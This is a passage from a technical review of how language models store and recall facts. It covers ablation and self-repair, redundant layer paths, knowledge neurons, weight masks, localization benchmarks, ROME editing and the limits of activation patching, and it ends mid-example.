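When the second layer received none of the first layer's output, it sometimes wrote a vector in the same direction as the missing one, especially early in the network. Patrawala and colleagues warn that such an extreme change puts the model in a state that never occurs normally, so this apparent compensation may not reflect how the model usually works. They also found no systematic correction between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, so such correction can't explain the backup heads there. They compared whole vectors, not contributions to an answer, so their results show that cancellation is common but not how often it hides a component's role in recalling a fact.

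The three mechanisms can occur together, but a small total effect means something different in each case:

| What happens when A is removed | What A did in the normal run | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another component begins to supply the answer | Supplied the answer, though a substitute was available | Remove A and the substitute together |
| A later component subtracts less | Added to the answer, but the later component cancelled part of it | Remove A and keep the later component at its normal output |
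| The final normalization divides by less | Contributed its full direct effect | Remove A and keep the normalization factor at its normal value |

In the second case, the small total effect is arguably the right measure of A's importance, because A and the response it triggered together added little to the answer, and a large direct effect would overstate A's role. In the first case, the direct effect is the better measure, because the total effect largely reflects what the substitute can do.

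### Several paths to the same fact

McGrath and colleagues intervened at the last token, where the model assembles its answer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for redundancy at the subject tokens, where Meng and colleagues located factual recall. Hochman and colleagues asked which layers must process the words "Angela Merkel" before the model can complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

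Their method uses two operations, both of which change only the vectors at the subject's tokens:

- *Lock* takes the subject's vectors after some layer and copies them into all higher layers, so that the subject gets no further processing. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" marks the point where the subject has had enough processing.
- *Isolate* sends the subject through a chosen set of layers only. The first of these layers receives the subject's embedding, and each of the others receives the output of the one before. All the layers in between receive vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". Later tokens that read the subject's vectors at a skipped layer therefore get information about the wrong person.

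The search for a path starts at the embedding and jumps to the highest layer that still leaves "German" as the answer. It keeps jumping this way until locking the result is enough. In the paper's illustration, locking works from layer 9 onwards. Jumping from the embedding to layer 5 changes the answer to "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German", and the next jump leads to layer 8. Hochman and colleagues call this set of layers a minimal path because the model needs every layer in it, though a shorter path may exist.

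They applied this to 2,000 prompts for each of two models, the 32-layer LLaMA 3.1 8B and the 36-layer Qwen3 8B, using only facts that the model recalled correctly and could express in one token. The paths averaged 5.91 steps in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step, and ended early, at layers 4.61 and 7.97 on average. Processing the subject of a given fact therefore usually takes several layers, but far from all of them.

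The word "non-contiguous" in the title describes the paths in Qwen better than those in LLaMA. In Qwen, 78.6 percent of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1 percent in LLaMA. For about two thirds of the facts in LLaMA, the path included every layer up to the one where it ended.

Hochman and colleagues then let the search jump to any layer, including those beyond the end of the first path. This produced a different path for 80.1 percent of the prompts in LLaMA and 82.7 percent in Qwen. The alternative paths were longer, averaging 9.47 steps in LLaMA and 10.47 in Qwen, and ended much later, at layers 13.93 and 18.06 on average. For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of the first path to the end of the alternative one also gave the right answer. So the layers of the two paths don't always correspond one to one, and there can be more than two paths through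 the network that give the right answer.

An ablation of the early layers could therefore leave "German" intact even if the model normally relies on them. But the paths in a pair only have to not be identical, so they can share layers, and removing a shared layer might block both.

### Whether the end of the path is enough

Hochman and colleagues ran four more tests with the subject's final vectors, meaning those at the end of each path. *Knockout* replaced the subject's vectors with the wrong person's in all layers above the path's end. *Downstream injection* put the final vectors into all of those higher layers and the wrong person's into all lower ones. *Path plus continuation* put the final vectors into the higher layers and the path's own layers, leaving the wrong person's only in the layers the path skipped. *Global broadcast* put the final vectors into every layer of the model.

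| Prompts with a wrong answer | LLaMA, primary path | LLaMA, alternative path | Qwen, primary path | Qwen, alternative path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knockout | 99.5% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Downstream injection | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |
| Path plus continuation | 34.5% | 48.3% | 53.2% | 64.6% |
| Global broadcast | 37.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 78.7% |

The knockout shows that the model needs the right subject in the layers above the path, but injecting the final vectors alone is often not enough to preserve the right answer. In LLaMA, it did so on 55.5 percent of prompts for the primary paths, but only 23.4 percent for the alternative ones. Hochman and colleagues conclude that a path often works as a unit, because later tokens also use the subject's vectors from the path's intermediate layers.

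In another test that supports this conclusion, a path layer was given the wrong person's vectors as input, but its normal output was restored at the subject's tokens, so it could pass the right information to the next layer of the path but not directly to later tokens. In LLaMA, 50.1 percent of the primary paths and 80.6 percent of the alternative ones needed at least one layer to send information directly to later tokens. About 15 percent of all paths needed this even in the first layer, where the model has presumably not yet worked out anything specific about the attribute.

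In some of the failures in the table, the vector may contain the fact but global broadcast may fail because the lowest layers process the vector poorly. These layers normally receive something close to an embedding, and a vector taken from the end of a path is an unusual input for them.

The location of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with vectors from the path itself instead of the wrong person's vectors, the lengths of the alternative paths hardly changed, but the paths ended later. The final layer rose on average from 13.93 to 17.73 in LLaMA and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the conflicting information from the wrong person forces the model to compute the attribute earlier.

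Their search is greedy, so it always takes the longest jump available and never goes back to try another. It also used only two upper limits for where a path may end. It probably missed many paths, so the counts are a lower bound on the redundancy. They don't know whether the model uses the deeper paths in a normal run. Those paths could be unused remnants of training that show up only when someone forces the subject through them.

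Hochman and colleagues take their results to mean that knowledge is stored across several layers, and use this to explain why the best place to edit a fact may differ from the place that tracing identifies. The results more directly support the weaker claim that several layers take part in the computation. As in causal tracing, a layer that the model needs might only combine "Angela" and "Merkel" into one person, or put the vector into a form that later attention heads can read.

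### Overdetermination and preemption

Redundancy is also an old problem in the philosophy of causation. On David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual account, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that most ablation studies assume this idea. He illustrates the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock would have been enough, so the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw or on Billy's, yet it seems wrong to say that neither caused it.

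In *overdetermination*, two neurons might each be able to drive a third close to its maximum. Removing either one then changes the third only slightly, so an experimenter who ablates neurons one at a time could miss both.

In a variant, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Here Suzy clearly broke the bottle, although it would also have broken without her. Philosophers call this *preemption*, and Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as cases of it. He says ordinary ablation would find the first cause and miss only the backup, but this is true only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup were perfect, removing the first cause wouldn't change the output, and one would have to look at direct effects to find that cause.

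The loss of a suppressing signal resembles another of Hall's examples, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Similarly, a layer's output can cause a later layer to cancel it, leaving the final answer the same as if neither had happened. Mueller concludes that one can't infer a component's effect on the output from a chain of local effects.

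He concedes that in 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each leaves a measurable trace. The alternative paths described by Hochman and colleagues would be cases of overdetermination if the model used both in the same normal run and either would have been enough on its own, but the experiments don't show whether it does.

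### What joint ablation can repair

The obvious remedy is to remove the component and its possible substitutes together. This works well for preemption, because the experimenter can ablate the known component first, then see which others become important. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads this way, and Gong and colleagues later based their conditional ablation method on the same idea. With overdetermination, however, the experimenter may have no known component to start from.

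Wang and colleagues turned joint ablation into a test of whether an explanation is complete. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the proposed circuit and $F$ the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit,

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. If the model contains two circuits, either of which is enough, and $C$ includes only one, then removing that one leaves $C$ empty while the model still gives the right answer. The test would reveal the missing circuit, whereas a check that $C$ can perform the task would not.

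They couldn't test every set of heads, so they tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built by a greedy search that added one head at a time to maximize the gap. The first two kinds produced only small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the model's normal logit difference. The circuit was therefore missing something even with the known backup heads included, and random joint ablations had not revealed it.

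Mueller recommends combining removal with the opposite intervention, activating a component on a prompt where it is normally inactive. If this produces the answer, the component can be a sufficient cause even though removing it changes nothing. This method doesn't require finding every substitute first. But a head that only moves the answer can also pass this test, as it can a restoration test.

Joint ablation also can't show which component supplied the answer in the normal run. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, the ablation results are the same whether both supplied it or one did while the other stayed inactive. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring what each component contributes when neither is ablated.

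Removing more components also increases the risk of general damage, so when recall fails, researchers need to compare the result with the effect of removing other sets of the same size and similar importance. Even if only the chosen set disrupted recall, that would not settle whether its components stored the fact. Removing all of a model's name movers and their backups would stop it from copying "Mary" from the prompt to the output, even though none of those heads had stored the name.

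## Whether removing neurons or weights affects only one fact

Whole layers and attention heads help recall many facts, so removing one is unlikely to affect only a single fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Individual neurons and weights are much smaller targets. If a model stores each fact in a few of them, an experimenter should be able to find and remove those few without damaging the model's other knowledge.

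### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT, a model from Google that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and computed a score for each neuron:

$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

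Here $\bar w_i$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the experimenter sets the neuron's activation to $w$. The method, integrated gradients, raises the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 small steps and adds up how strongly the probability responds at each step.

Since the formula varies only one neuron, the integral is $P(\bar w_i) - P(0)$. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.35 with the neuron set to zero, the score is 0.05. The score is therefore the effect of ablating that neuron alone by setting it to zero, and it misses redundant neurons just as single-neuron ablation does.

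A neuron might also score highly because it responds to the wording of the prompt. Dai and colleagues assumed that different wordings of a fact share the neurons that express it but not the neurons that deal with grammar or vocabulary. They used an average of 8.63 wordings per relation and, for each wording, kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the maximum. From these, they selected the neurons shared by more than 70 percent of the wordings. They then adjusted the 70 percent threshold until the facts of a relation had between two and five neurons on average. The final average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore largely results from these settings and is not evidence that a fact occupies about four neurons.

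Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Zeroing neurons selected by activation alone lowered it by only 1.5 percent. The attribution score is clearly better at finding influential neurons, although some drop was expected because the score selects neurons by how much zeroing them lowers the answer's probability. A 29 percent fall takes the probability of "Dublin" from 0.40 to about 0.28, so the model keeps most of the answer's probability without these neurons.

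The neurons were only partly specific to their facts. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations. Almost a third of a fact's neurons may therefore help to produce capitals or birthplaces in general. Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons' activations on sentences from the web. The average activation was 0.485 for sentences containing both the subject and the (masked) answer, and 0.019 for sentences selected only for containing the subject. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded most to sentences that called Dublin the capital, and weakly to one that called it an iconic destination. But Dai and colleagues did not separately test sentences about other countries' capitals, which would have shown whether these neurons respond to Ireland's capital specifically or to capitals in general.

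In another test, they deleted the value vectors of the 20 neurons most often linked to a relation's facts. For places of birth, this raised the perplexity from 1,450 to 2,996, while the perplexity for other relations rose by only 1 percent. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that the model assigns to the right word, so this probability fell from about 0.07 to 0.03 percent. BERT already predicted birthplaces poorly before the deletion. For citizenship, which it predicted much better, the perplexity rose from 28 to 38.

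The search also covered only the position of the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, so it could not have found a neuron that supplies the city at the word "Ireland". Most of the neurons it found were in the top layers, and some may only promote answers of the right type, like the last-position MLP layers that Chughtai and colleagues studied in Pythia.

### The same method finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammar rather than to facts about the world. They used pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses" to search BERT for the neurons behind the choice of "this", "that", "these" or "those".

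Niu and colleagues found that one neuron in layer 9 was a knowledge neuron for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those". Another, in layer 10, was a knowledge neuron for 93 percent of the combinations with "this" and 75 percent of those with "that". Neither was among the knowledge neurons for the opposite grammatical number. By their measures, grammar was about as localized as facts, and the neurons for both were in the same layers.

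Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less probable and most singular words more probable. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. This suggests that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

The edit changed the probabilities but rarely changed the model's choice between the right and the wrong form. In four sets of sentence pairs, it changed at most 5.2 percent of the choices. Even a large drop in probability can leave the choice the same. If "those" has a probability of 0.60 and "that" has 0.01, "those" can lose half of its probability and still be far more likely. Niu and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in only 1.7 to 47.9 percent of cases, depending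 on the model and dataset.

They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. The experiment does not establish this, because the same layers could store both grammar and facts. But it shows that a neuron can pass the whole selection procedure, and have the expected effect when zeroed, without storing any fact. Anyone arguing that a neuron stores Ireland's capital would have to rule out that it only influences whether the model outputs the names of capitals, as the plural neuron does with plural words.

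### Searching for the weights to remove

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, made specificity part of the search. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a mask, a list of yes-or-no decisions about which weights to remove, rather than scoring each part separately. Each decision depended on a trainable number, and training treated the decision as gradual so that gradient descent could adjust that number.

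The targets were small groups of related facts, such as "A cafe is a type of restaurant", and not single facts. Let $p$ be the intact model's prediction, $q$ the prediction after the removal, $U$ a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and $D$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The training minimized

$$1.5\,D(U\,\|\,q)_{\text{target facts}} + D(p\,\|\,q)_{\text{other facts}} + D(p\,\|\,q)_{\text{ordinary text}} + \lambda\cdot\text{share removed}.$$

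The first term pushes the model towards total uncertainty about the target facts. The next two keep its other predictions as they were, and the last keeps the number of removed weights small.

The table shows the average changes in perplexity for GPT-2 small across seven groups of 11 to 19 facts from the lexical database WordNet. The masks covered only the upper half of the layers. The original perplexities are in brackets.

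| What they removed | Share removed | Target facts (162.4) | Other facts (73.2) | Ordinary text (37.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Selected neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Removing selected weights was far more specific than removing selected neurons. Bayazit and colleagues suggest superposition as the reason. The results for weights also held when they worded the facts in 20 other ways, and in GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

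The "other facts" in the table were not in the training data, which makes their stability more convincing. But to avoid giving away the target facts, Bayazit and colleagues had excluded every fact that shared an entity with any of the targets, including many of the facts most likely to be damaged. The 1.4 percent of weights removed is still roughly 600,000 weights for an average of 14 facts, since the upper half of GPT-2 small has about 42 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices.

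This average combines very different results for different groups of facts. For facts about types of magnitude, the perplexity rose by 2,217 from about 300, while for types of building it rose by 62 from about 52. The model also didn't predict the target facts very well before the removal, ranking the right word 45th on average.

### Storage or an effective block

The training rewards any removal that makes the model uncertain about the target facts without affecting the rest, whether or not the removed weights contain those facts. Suppose an early layer adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", while two groups of late weights add 4 and −4 on the same prompt, so the late weights contribute nothing on balance. Removing the group that adds 4 lowers the logit from 3 to −1, while removing the early layer's contribution would lower it only to 0. Oskin found that large contributions that mostly cancel are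 common in language models, so a search over millions of weights may well find groups like this.

If each mask found where a fact is stored, repeating the search should select mostly the same weights. Bayazit and colleagues trained three masks for each of three groups of facts, starting from different random seeds. Of the weights selected by any of a group's three masks, only about 3.7 percent were selected by all three. The figure was almost the same, 3.6 percent, for masks trained on three different groups of facts. Both are far above the roughly 0.01 percent expected if the masks were spread evenly and independently over the weights. The overlap therefore seems to reflect where masks tend to fall in general, for instance in certain attention heads, rather than which facts they were trained on.

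Removing only the weights common to all three masks for a group of facts raised the perplexity of those facts by 8, while removing all the weights in a single mask raised it by 379. Removing every weight that appeared in at least one of the three masks raised it by 1,984, but also raised the perplexity of other facts by 45. These results show no sign of a small core of weights that stores the facts and appears in every mask.

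These results are consistent with blocking, but also with storage spread over many weights, where removing any of several subsets is enough to suppress a fact. Masks limited to the last three of the 12 layers suppressed the target facts at least as well as masks over the last six, with slight damage to other facts. This doesn't show whether the last layers hold the facts or are just a convenient place to block an answer that earlier layers have computed.

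To test whether further training restores suppressed facts, Bayazit and colleagues trained a mask to suppress the facts behind 363 test questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. They then trained the damaged model on the benchmark's separate training questions and compared it with an intact model given the same training.

| What the further training could change | Accuracy lost with selected weights removed | With random weights removed |
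| --- | --- | --- |
| Only a new output layer for choosing answers | 14.4 points | 3.2 points |
| The output layer and small added matrices | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| All weights | 3.6 points | gain of 2.4 points |

The damaged model did barely better than guessing among the five options when training changed only a new output layer. It recovered much of the loss when training could change more of the model. The training questions may have taught it some of the missing facts, but they did not include the test questions, so the recovery suggests that part of the information had survived the removal. Removing the selected weights still did more lasting damage than removing random ones, so it is unlikely that the masks only blocked the answers.

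Training a mask only to select weights that can express the target facts yielded a small set of weights. Removing them raised the perplexity of those facts but also made the model worse on other facts. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that such a set can compute the answers by itself without being the weights that produce them in the full model.

### Known locations and memorized text

In these experiments, nobody knows where the information is stored, so nobody can check whether the search found it. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) addresses this with two benchmarks. INJ puts new information into weights that the experimenter has chosen, then tests whether a method finds them. DEL uses text that the model memorized during ordinary training. The location of that text is unknown, so DEL tests whether deleting the neurons that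 a method selects erases the target text and leaves other memorized text intact.

*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that results on the two benchmarks were positively correlated. Integrated gradients and two methods based on pruning, which removes parts a network can do without, did well on both. But in the deletion test, every method had trouble erasing the target without affecting the rest. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) likewise reports that removing the selected neurons often affected other memorized sequences.

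A method can therefore find information that someone deliberately put in a known place, yet fail to isolate information that the model learned in the usual way. This is some evidence that the problem lies partly in the network and not only in the search. If the neurons that hold one passage also hold parts of others, deleting them would have side effects even if the search had identified them perfectly. But the injected information may also be easier to find because it is more concentrated than anything ordinary training produces, so success on the first benchmark doesn't guarantee equal success on the second.

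### One fact in several formats

Unlike a memorized passage, which has a fixed wording, a fact can answer many questions. The method for selecting knowledge neurons assumes that these uses share the same neurons. It discards neurons that matter for only a few wordings, so it can't test this assumption. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) warns that locating neurons with a single query may give inaccurate results, because a model's performance varies greatly between queries. It also mentions a study that found "degenerate" knowledge neurons, subsets that can each express the same fact independently.

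*Knowledge Localization* (2024) proposes an alternative called *query localization*, in which the neurons an experimenter finds are tied to the query rather than to the fact itself. If so, an ablation that stops the model from completing "The capital of Ireland is" might still leave it able to answer a question about Dublin.

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva looked for signs of this during training. They followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of the openly released language model OLMo-3-7B. They tested each fact with six tasks, including completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing among four options and judging whether a statement is true. They counted a fact as available in a task when the probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, averaged more than 0.6 over ten wordings.

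If all tasks draw on one store, a fact that the model can use in one task should become available in every other task that the model is able to do. Let $E(f,t)$ be the first checkpoint at which fact $f$ is available in task $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ the first at which it is available in any other task, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the first at which at least a quarter of all facts are available in task $t$. The prediction is then

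$$E(f,t) \le \max\bigl(E(f,\bar t),\, E(\cdot,t)\bigr).$$

This failed for 47.9 percent of the 1,031 testable combinations of a fact and a task. The failure rate was similar with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8.

But the prediction is stricter than the idea of a shared store. The model counts as able to do a task when a quarter of the facts are available in it, and the formula then predicts that every fact the model knows from elsewhere will be available at once. If a model improves gradually at multiple-choice questions, many facts will become available later than predicted, even if all tasks draw on the same store. A separate statistical test doesn't depend on this timing. It checks whether the log-probability of an answer is the sum of one term for the fact and one for the task, and it finds that interactions between the two explain 23 percent of the variance in the final model. But a log-probability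 can't rise above zero, so easy facts and easy tasks can interact for reasons unrelated to storage.

Elhelo and colleagues found the parameter sets mentioned earlier, each specific to one fact in one task, by adapting Bayazit and colleagues' masks to attention heads and neurons. They also required that restoring a set's activations bring back the answer when placeholders replace the subject. In OLMo-2-7B, removing a set for a country's official language lowered accuracy on that fact in the set's task by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the task. Accuracy fell by at most 8 percent on the same fact in other tasks and on other facts in the same task.

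The sets for different tasks don't overlap because components selected for one task were not available to the next, so the lack of overlap is not a finding. Elhelo and colleagues also did not determine how many sets one could find for the same fact within a *single* task. If there were several, as the masks with different random seeds suggest there may be, separate sets for separate tasks would be less surprising. The selective losses are stronger evidence, but they could come from the last steps towards an answer, where the model has to output "Paris" in one task and the letter of an option in another.

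Tasks that required producing an answer were easier to separate than tasks that required choosing or judging one. They scored 0.11 on average, compared with 0.21, on a scale where 0 means that one can remove a set completely without side effects. In training, too, facts available in a production task usually became available in other tasks more reliably than facts available in a choice task.

The clearest evidence that a fact can survive such an ablation comes from letting the model reason before it answers. Elhelo and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B which countries various landmarks are in and removed the components they had located for each task. Accuracy fell by 20 to 72 percent when the model had to answer directly, but by only 12 to 30 percent when it could write out intermediate steps first. In many cases, then, the ablation had removed one way of producing the country, but the model could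 still reach it. Writing out steps also made the model more sensitive to losing components located for *other* tasks. Removing the most harmful of these sets lowered accuracy by up to 8 percent with direct answers and by 11 to 31 percent with reasoning. This fits the idea that reasoning uses several routes to a fact, though a longer answer also has more steps that the damage can disrupt.

If an ablation makes the model fail on "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the experimenter should repeat the question in other wordings and formats, and let the model reason before it answers. If the model then answers "France", the removed part was not the fact's only store. If it never does, the removed part still might not store the fact, because the model might need that part to recognize the tower. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* suggests that causal methods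 generally locate something related to the entity instead of the whole fact, so the experimenter should also ask about other facts about the tower, such as its height.

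## Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

Asking for the Eiffel Tower's height after an ablation helps show how much else the model has lost. Another test is to change a fact instead of removing it. If rewriting one layer's weights makes the model place the tower in Rome but leaves its answers about other landmarks unchanged, the edit seems to show that the layer stored the tower's location. Meng and colleagues used this kind of test to check the results of causal tracing.

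### Writing a new fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the second weight matrix, $W$, of a single MLP layer. This matrix turns the activations of the layer's neurons into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat it as a memory in which each key is a pattern of activity across all the layer's neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues had given each neuron its own key. If $k$ is the pattern for a subject, the memory returns the vector $Wk$.

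Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps:

1. Find the tower's key $k_*$ by averaging the neurons' activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over about 50 short random texts that end in the name.
2. Find a value $v_*$ by searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes to the predictions for "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the tower as a tower.
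3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$, with as little change as possible for other keys.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which neurons tend to be active together. The change to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

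The earlier two-fact matrix shows what $C$ does. The tower's key was $(1, 0)$ and the Colosseum's was $(0.6, 0.8)$, so $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(1, -0.75)$. ROME adds $d\,(1, -0.75)$ to the matrix, where $d$ is the difference between the new value and the old output. The tower's output changes by $d$, and the Colosseum's by $(0.6 - 0.6)\,d$, which is zero. The earlier, simpler edit changed both outputs. A real layer handles far more keys than it has neurons, so ROME can reduce such side effects but not avoid them all.

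In a test with 10,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, the model edited with ROME gave the requested answer 99.8 percent of the time. That score is not impressive on its own, because ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 percent, though only 47.2 percent on paraphrased questions. Meng and colleagues therefore looked for edits that carried over to new wordings and left other subjects alone. They report that ROME achieved both on CounterFact, while the other methods achieved one at the expense of the other.

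Causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. ROME wrote a new fact there, and the model then applied it to prompts with new wording, much as it does with facts from its training. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that these layers store factual associations. That inference also requires edits elsewhere to work less well, and Meng and colleagues had compared the results of tracing and editing only in averages over many facts.

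### Whether edits work best where tracing points

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time and recorded what share of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers between 1 and 28, and scored the edit by how much of the possible rise in the false answer's probability it achieved:

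$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to overwrite there, as they should be if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at that layer (−0.13) and close to zero at most others. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods usually change in this model. ROME nevertheless had an average score of 99 percent at layer 6 and more than 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last.

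Hase and colleagues also asked how much of the variance in the rewrite score they could predict. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent, the tracing effect alone 1.6 percent, and both together 94.8 percent. These figures partly reflect that nearly every ROME edit succeeds, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the variance between layers probably comes from the poor results at layer 28.

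Their other experiments are more informative for this reason. They used three more editing methods: fine-tuning one layer, fine-tuning five layers, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers. They also varied the goal of the edit:

- *Tracing reversal*: make the model give the answer it gave when noise obscured the subject.
- *Fact erasure*: make the correct answer less probable.
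- *Fact amplification*: make the correct answer more probable.
- *Fact forcing*: add noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and make the model give the correct answer anyway.

Across these goals and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, leaving 41.5 percent that tracing could have explained. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, and no more than 0.3 for fact erasure, the goal closest to ablation.

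The clearest relation appeared in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. The effect was statistically significant, but with ROME and MEMIT it was below 1 point. Hase and colleagues attribute the relation to the noisy input, because the other variants had already changed the target answer and the direction of the edit without producing it. Even in fact forcing, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than using each fact's trace to choose the layer. Their main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

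### Overwriting a fact without finding it

The update formula helps explain why the location matters so little. It makes the matrix return $v_*$ for $k_*$ whatever the matrix contained before, even random numbers. Whether the model then answers "Rome" depends on whether some vector at that layer and token can make the later layers produce that answer, not on whether the edited matrix used to supply "Paris". Suppose layer 8 adds 4 to the logit of "Paris", and an edit makes layer 15 add 9 to the logit of "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", although layer 8 still adds 4 to the logit of "Paris".

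One can therefore defend causal tracing by saying, as Hase and colleagues do, that it answers a different question from editing. Tracing is used to find which activations carry information about the fact during a run, while editing tests where a change to the weights best alters the answer. A missing correlation between the two doesn't refute the tracing results. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token, where ROME also works better on average than at other tokens.

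This defence also means that a successful edit can't confirm the results of tracing. If edits succeed 99 percent of the time in a layer that stores the fact and 96 percent of the time in one that doesn't, success raises the odds of storage by a factor of only 1.03. A successful edit would be good evidence of storage only if similar edits usually failed in layers that don't store the fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This resembles the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. That conjecture is consistent with the high scores in neighbouring layers, but the scores at layers 21 and 25 of 28 are harder to explain with it. The two papers also cite conflicting evidence on how interchangeable layers are. Meng and colleagues cite a study in which reordering the layers had little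 effect, while Hase and colleagues cite one in which arbitrary swaps did great damage.

### Patching one direction can open an unused route

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, proposed a mechanism by which an edit could work in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. They started from a form of activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation along one direction. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are a component's activations on two prompts, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ their projections on a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from A into B gives

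$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v.$$

The patch changes the answer only if the two prompts differ along $v$ and later layers respond to $v$. Even then, the model may not use $v$ to tell the prompts apart, because $v$ can be the sum of two directions that each have only one of these properties. The prompts differ along a *disconnected* direction, but nothing later responds to it. A *dormant* direction could change the answer, but its value hardly varies on ordinary prompts. Because $v$ combines the two, the difference along the disconnected direction causes the patch to move the activation along the dormant one as well.

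Their smallest example has three neurons. The input $x$ is copied to neurons 1 and 3, neuron 2 is always 0, and the output is neuron 3's activation minus twice neuron 2's. An input of 1 stands for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum. An output of 1 stands for "Paris" and −1 for "Rome". The direction is $v = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
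| Tower | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colosseum | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Colosseum, with neuron 1 from the tower run | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Colosseum, with neuron 2 from the tower run | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Colosseum, with both from the tower run | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Colosseum, patched along $v$ | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

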